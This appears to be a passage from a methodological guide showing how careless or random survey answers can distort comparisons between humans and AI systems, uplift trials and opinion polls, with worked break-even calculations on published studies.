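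The best way to detect hidden AI use is to combine technical records with a confidential survey stating that honest answers won't affect participants' pay. Repeating the survey every few weeks would get answers from people who later drop out, and would rely less on memory than a single question at the end.

The main analysis should be intention-to-treat, including everyone who was assigned to a group. In a laboratory trial, researchers can usually count people who left as not having completed the task, because they know those people handed in no result. In a survey or writing task, where a missing answer might have been a good one, they should report bounds on the effect. The guidelines recommend a complier estimate as a check on the main result, and researchers should calculate it for several plausible rates of hidden AI use. They can then add a per-protocol analysis, reporting how many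 people were excluded from each group and why they left.

The guidelines recommend a threshold of P < 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects. Neither cell culture result meets it. The guidelines also recommend planning for enough participants to meet this threshold, which is expensive. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR. Preventing people from giving up may therefore be cheaper than recruiting enough others to make up for them. The guidelines are new, and nobody has yet tested whether following them produces better trials.

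## Working out how far a published conclusion could move

A reader who has only the published paper can't fit a mixture model or rerun the trial, but can often calculate the break-even share, which is the share of answers that would have to be careless for the paper's conclusion to be wrong. Carelessness is a poor explanation for the result if the break-even share is far above any realistic share of careless answers, but if it is only a few percent, the conclusion depends on how attentive the participants were.

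### The calculation

The calculation has five steps:

1. Find the chance level, the exclusion rules and the design, including which groups the researchers compared and whether they randomized the order of the options.
2. Correct the result for several careless shares, such as 5%, 10% and 20%.
3. Find the share at which the conclusion changes.
4. Check whether the evidence on similar participants makes that share plausible.
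5. Consider separately whether one group could have been more careless than the other, and whether careless people could have answered in a pattern or used a chatbot.

The correction in step 2 rearranges the basic equation for random answers:

attentive score = (observed score − c × g) / (1 − c)

Suppose a paper reports that people score 82% on a test with four options per question and that an AI system scores 85%. If 10% of the human answers were random, attentive people scored (82 − 0.1 × 25) / 0.9, or about 88%, which puts them ahead of the AI system.

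The break-even share is the value of c at which the attentive score equals the AI system's score, T:

break-even share = (T − observed score) / (T − g)

In this example, a careless share of (85 − 82) / (85 − 25), or 5%, would explain the 3-point gap. That share is quite possible on Prolific before any exclusions, so these numbers don't establish that the AI system outperforms people who are paying attention.

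Exclusions can change that verdict. If a careless person passes the attention checks with probability s and an attentive person fails them with probability f, the careless share among the people who remain is:

remaining share = c × s / [c × s + (1 − c) × (1 − f)]

One four-option check (s = 25%, f = 5%) reduces a careless share of 10% to about 2.8%. The corrected human score is then 83.6%, and the AI system stays ahead. This estimate is optimistic, because some careless people read enough to pass the check.

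The break-even share is also only as precise as the scores. If sampling error puts the human score anywhere from 80% to 84%, the break-even share could be anywhere from 8.3% down to 1.7%, so the calculation is worth repeating with both ends of the confidence interval.

### Human baselines

Because random answers lower only the human score, they can create a false win for the AI system but not for people.

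*Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) showed people and AI models photographs of someone looking at one of two, three or four objects on a table, and asked which object the person was looking at. The 59 human participants, recruited through Prolific, each saw 45 test photographs and 7 attention checks, photographs so easy that anyone concentrating should get them right. Some failed at least one check, but the researchers kept everyone in the analysis.

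People got 94% of the photographs with two objects right, which limits how large the careless share could be. If attentive people were always right and careless people guessed, 12% of the answers were careless, since 0.88 × 100% + 0.12 × 50% = 94%. If attentive people sometimes made mistakes, the careless share was lower. The next table applies this 12% limit, and a more moderate 5%, to all three kinds of photograph.

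| Objects | People, as published | Corrected for 5% careless | Corrected for 12% careless | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 96% | 100% | 64% |
| 3 | 88% | 91% | 95% | 46% |
| 4 | 76% | 79% | 83% | 31% |

The true careless share was probably below 12%. Participants who passed all seven checks correctly answered 99.3% of the test photographs that were as easy as the checks, but many of the other two-object photographs were harder because the objects stood closer together. The correction also assumes that people were equally careless however many objects a photograph showed.

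The conclusion that people did much better than these models is safe, because every correction widens the gap. Participants who secretly used a chatbot are not a serious concern either, because chatbots did so badly at the task that their answers would have lowered the human score. The people and GPT-5.2 saw different photographs, but Zhang and colleagues consider the two sets about equally hard, and the gap of 45 points on four objects is large enough that the conclusion would hold even if they were somewhat wrong.

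The same baseline would be much less reliable for judging a better model. A later model that scored 80% with four objects would beat the published 76%, but the break-even share would be (80 − 76) / (80 − 25), or about 7%, which is within the limit set by the two-object photographs.

Some published comparisons are this close. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* compared Prolific participants with GPT-5-mini on several sets of questions. On Hidden Agenda, a set about deception, individual participants averaged 77.8% and the model scored 81.7%. The break-even share would be about 12% if the questions had two options and 7% if they had four. Only 1% of participants failed the study's three easy checks, so probably few clicked at random throughout, but people who lost concentration now and then could still have passed.

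People's majority answers scored 83.3%, ahead of the model by only one of the 60 questions. The correction formula doesn't apply to majority answers, because voting already removes much of the random error. The small number of questions is a bigger concern here than carelessness.

Participants in the same study averaged 38.3% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options, and the model scored 68.2%. About 69% of the human answers would have had to be random for attentive participants to equal the model. Carelessness is therefore very unlikely to explain the model's lead. The participants weren't scientists, though, so the result doesn't show how the model compares with experts.

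Readers can make these calculations only if researchers describe their baselines in enough detail. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), which covers chemical and biological evaluations, asks AI developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them. It also asks for statistics on human performance, the test conditions, and any differences between the tests given to people and to the AI system. A developer with no human baseline should explain why one would not be appropriate or feasible.

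Published reports often fall short of this standard. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with it. All three included several of the recommended details, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few were missing from all of them. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined reports on 101 benchmarks for models that interpret images. Of these, 49 included a human baseline, but only one stated a time limit for the human participants and only one gave the screen resolution. A time limit matters because people who have to hurry may guess.

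A baseline would be far easier to judge if researchers also reported how many participants failed each attention check and the average score of those who passed them all. Researchers who used checks already have both numbers.

### The uplift result of 5% against 17%

When the share of careless respondents may differ between groups, the calculation has to show how large the difference would need to be to explain the result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that novices answered about 5% of biology questions correctly without AI and over 17% with it. The gap might have arisen because the people without AI stopped trying.

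Suppose AI gave no help, so that attentive people would score 17% with or without it. Suppose also that careless answers always score zero and that nobody using AI was careless. For the control group to score 5%, the share of careless control answers, c, would have to satisfy (1 − c) × 17% = 5%, which gives c = 71%.

These assumptions favor the carelessness explanation. If careless controls sometimes guessed correctly, it would take even more of them to bring the average down to 5%. With a chance level of 3%, the break-even share is 86%. If careless answers instead always scored zero, but 20% of the answers given with AI were also careless, it is 76%.

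Sampling error, by contrast, could lower the break-even share. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87. With an odds ratio of 2.63 and a control score of 5%, the score with AI would be about 12% and the break-even share would fall to 59%.

Even 59% is far above the 10% that is reasonable to assume for a short study on Prolific, or the 25% for an opt-in marketplace. But those two figures come from short surveys, while the novices had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, and more people may give up on a long and nearly impossible task. Evidence from within the study is therefore more useful.

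The ten people who answered the written questions worked both with and without AI, so for carelessness to explain the whole gain, they would have had to be careless on most of their answers without AI and on none with it. The break-even share is also high on individual tests, at 75% on a test about human pathogens, where scores rose from 10.4% to 41.3%, and 79% on a coding task done by a different group, where scores rose from 16.7% to 77.8%. Both groups would have had to be careless to a similar and extreme degree.

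Confidence ratings also suggest that at least some controls were working on the questions. When controls said they were 100% confident, they were right about 35% of the time, far above their overall average. People answering at random would not have known when they were right. Some of this pattern may come from easier tests, on which people were more confident and more accurate.

So carelessness among controls almost certainly didn't produce the whole effect, but it could have inflated it. The next table shows what attentive controls would have scored if careless answers scored zero and nobody using AI was careless.

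| Careless share of control answers | Score of attentive controls | Score with AI divided by this score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 3.4 |
| 10% | 5.6% | 3.1 |
| 30% | 7.1% | 2.4 |
| 50% | 10% | 1.7 |
| 71% | 17% | 1.0 |

If 30% of the control answers were careless, AI would have multiplied attentive people's accuracy by 2.4 instead of 3.4. A reader can be much more confident that AI raised the scores than that it more than tripled them.

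The calculation also can't show how AI raised the scores. If bored participants pasted in the AI's answers, the gap between the groups would still be real, because access to AI would have raised scores. But the gap would mainly measure how well the AI answers biology questions, and it would be weaker evidence that novices had learned something or could do the work themselves.

### Surveys that report rare or alarming opinions

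A December 2023 poll by The Economist and the polling company YouGov made international news with a result that was almost certainly wrong, according to Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024). The poll appeared to show that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth. It used an opt-in panel, where bogus respondents are common.

Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked people are learning the wrong lesson* describes a Pew Research Center survey of a panel recruited by random sampling, in which very few young people denied the Holocaust. Young people in Pew's survey also held less conservative views on abortion than those in the YouGov poll, and many other polls had results similar to Pew's on abortion. The problem therefore seems to extend beyond one misunderstood question.

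For an opinion that no attentive person holds, the break-even share has a simple form. If a fraction q of careless people endorse the opinion:

break-even share = observed share / q

If careless respondents choose between yes and no at random, q is 1/2, and they must make up 40% of the sample to produce a false result of 20%. If they say yes to everything, 20% of the sample is enough. This is why step 5 covers response patterns. In an earlier Pew study that Mercer cites, 15% of opt-in respondents who gave their age as 18 to 29 answered yes to at least 10 of 16 questions, many of them about uncommon characteristics. If a group of that size had also agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, it would have accounted for 15 of the 20 percentage points. Pew used different samples, so this is only a rough guide to what happened in the YouGov poll.

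Surveys about AI are prone to the same error. Suppose 8% of respondents on an opt-in panel say they would help an AI system escape human control. Careless respondents could account for this entire result if they made up 16% of the sample and said yes half the time, or if they made up 8% and always said yes. In Mercer's own survey, 10% of respondents claimed to have visited the International Space Station. A researcher using a similar panel should expect around 8% to say yes even if no attentive person would help the AI system.

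One safeguard is to ask about an impossible claim alongside the alarming one, in the same format, and publish both figures. If 10% claim to have been to space and 12% say they would help the AI system, there is little evidence that anyone meant to say they would help. If 30% say they would help, careless answers are much less likely to explain the whole figure.

Researchers can do even better by requiring several answers that a careless person is unlikely to give together. Suppose a survey asks whether AI systems should take over the government. The researcher could count people as supporters only if they say yes, disagree with a later statement that elected politicians should always be able to overrule AI systems, and choose "permanently" from ten options for how long the AI systems should govern. Someone who answers at random has a 2.5% chance of doing all three (1/2 × 1/2 × 1/10). If a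 fifth of the sample answered at random, they would add only half a percentage point to measured support, compared with 10 points on a single yes/no question.

The reversed statement also rules out people who agree with everything. Shuffling the ten options makes it unlikely that someone who always picks the last one will count as a supporter. The researcher can easily test this design by putting people who failed attention checks back into the sample, which should barely change the result.

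The strict definition misses people who make one mistake or who support a milder version of the idea. It measures committed support, so it will usually give a lower figure than a single question would, even in an attentive sample. It also doesn't protect against survey agents, which can easily give consistent answers.

### When a result survives exclusions

Many papers report their results with and without the people who failed attention checks. If the conclusion holds both ways, readers have some reason to trust it, but they should look at how much the estimate moved and whom the check removed.

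In the AI-regulation survey, 39% of respondents failed the check, but Lundgren and Tallberg describe their results, including the preference for safety over innovation, as "substantively unchanged" among the 8,631 who passed.

The same paper reports that respondents chose the first of the two proposals 55.8% of the time, which is independent evidence of careless answering. People who automatically chose the first proposal would account for 11.6% of the choices if everyone else split evenly, because 0.884 × 50% + 0.116 × 100% = 55.8%. Safety and innovation appeared equally often in each position, so this habit favored neither, but it would have diluted the 12-point preference for safety. Correcting for it gives 12 / 0.884, or about 14 points. The survey's main conclusion therefore still holds after the exclusions and after a correction for the one careless pattern that readers can see.

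Its comparisons between countries need more caution. Lundgren and Tallberg found the weakest preferences for safety in China and India, and suggest that people there may care more about economic growth driven by technology. But random answers make any preference look weaker, and more people failed the attention check in India than in any other country, so random answers could also explain the result. This explanation fits China less well, since only 31% failed there. The country results also changed little when only people who passed were included, which is evidence against this explanation in India too.

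In China, the preference for safety wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.072). Chinese respondents may still have had a preference, since random answers make real preferences harder to detect. The preference was significant in the analysis without survey weights.

An unchanged result is less reassuring if the check was poor, because estimates will hardly move if the check missed most of the careless people or mainly removed people who had read the questions. If an effect is 12 points in the full sample and 13 among those who passed (the 13 is an illustration), the exclusions removed random answerers equal to about 1 − 12/13, or 8%, of the full sample. If 39% of people failed, most of them must have given usable answers. The calculation doesn't count careless people who passed.

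Exclusions can also reverse a conclusion. Before any screening, Trump led Harris by 2 points among voters aged 18 to 29 in Mercer's survey. Harris led by 3 points after the researchers removed people who had failed the trap questions, and by 6 points when they used the automated screening service instead.

Screening can also make a figure less accurate. In the same survey, 84% of people who said they were registered to vote also said they had voted. Both kinds of screening raised this to 87%, although a better estimate of the true figure was about 77%. The option for having voted came last in a fixed list, and careless people tend to choose options near the top, so their answers had probably offset some of the exaggeration by everyone else. A large change after exclusions shows that the result depends on the excluded people, but the reader needs other evidence to decide which version is more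 accurate.

### Conclusions from sturdy to fragile

The next table ranks common conclusions from most to least robust to careless answers. The ranking is a judgment based on typical effect sizes and typical shares of careless respondents.

| Conclusion | Why it is sturdy or fragile |
|---|---|
| People outperform an AI system by a wide margin | Random answers lower only the human score, so the true lead is larger. |
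| A treatment has a large effect in a randomized experiment | Random answers shrink the effect. To create it, one group would have to be far more careless than the other. |
| Most people prefer one option, and the researchers randomized the order | Random answers move the result toward an even split but can't reverse the majority, except by chance in a small sample. |
| An effect or a gap between ratings has a particular size | Even a modest careless share changes the size, and Elo gaps between very unequal models shrink most. |
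| An AI system narrowly outperforms people | A careless share of a few percent can be enough to reverse the result. |
| An explanation or tool has no effect | The result would look much the same if participants had not read the explanation or used the tool. |
| One kind of person differs from another, or two traits are correlated | Nobody assigned people to these groups at random, and carelessness often varies between them. |
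| A small minority holds an extreme view, according to one question | Careless answers could account for every endorsement. |

A study's own numbers matter more than its place in the table. GPT-5-mini's lead on GPQA Diamond belongs near the top, because 69% of the human answers would have to be random to erase it. A null result is also much more robust if a positive control shows that participants read the explanations.

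AI-assisted answers could reverse the ranking of people and an AI system. A human win is reliable only if chatbots are bad at the task or the researchers could prevent their use. In the earlier example, a fifth of participants used a chatbot, which raised the human average from 70% to 75%. An AI system that scored 73% would appear to lose to people, although it did better than the attentive ones.

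Labels for single items can be more fragile than averages over the same data. When five people vote three to two on whether a chatbot's reply is harmful, one careless vote can decide the label. The disputed finding that filtering annotators flipped 18.6% of harm labels came from a dataset with unusually many such borderline cases. A researcher who needs only the overall rate of harmful replies can tolerate some of these errors, because flips in opposite directions partly cancel out. That cancellation doesn't help someone who uses the labels to decide which replies to block.
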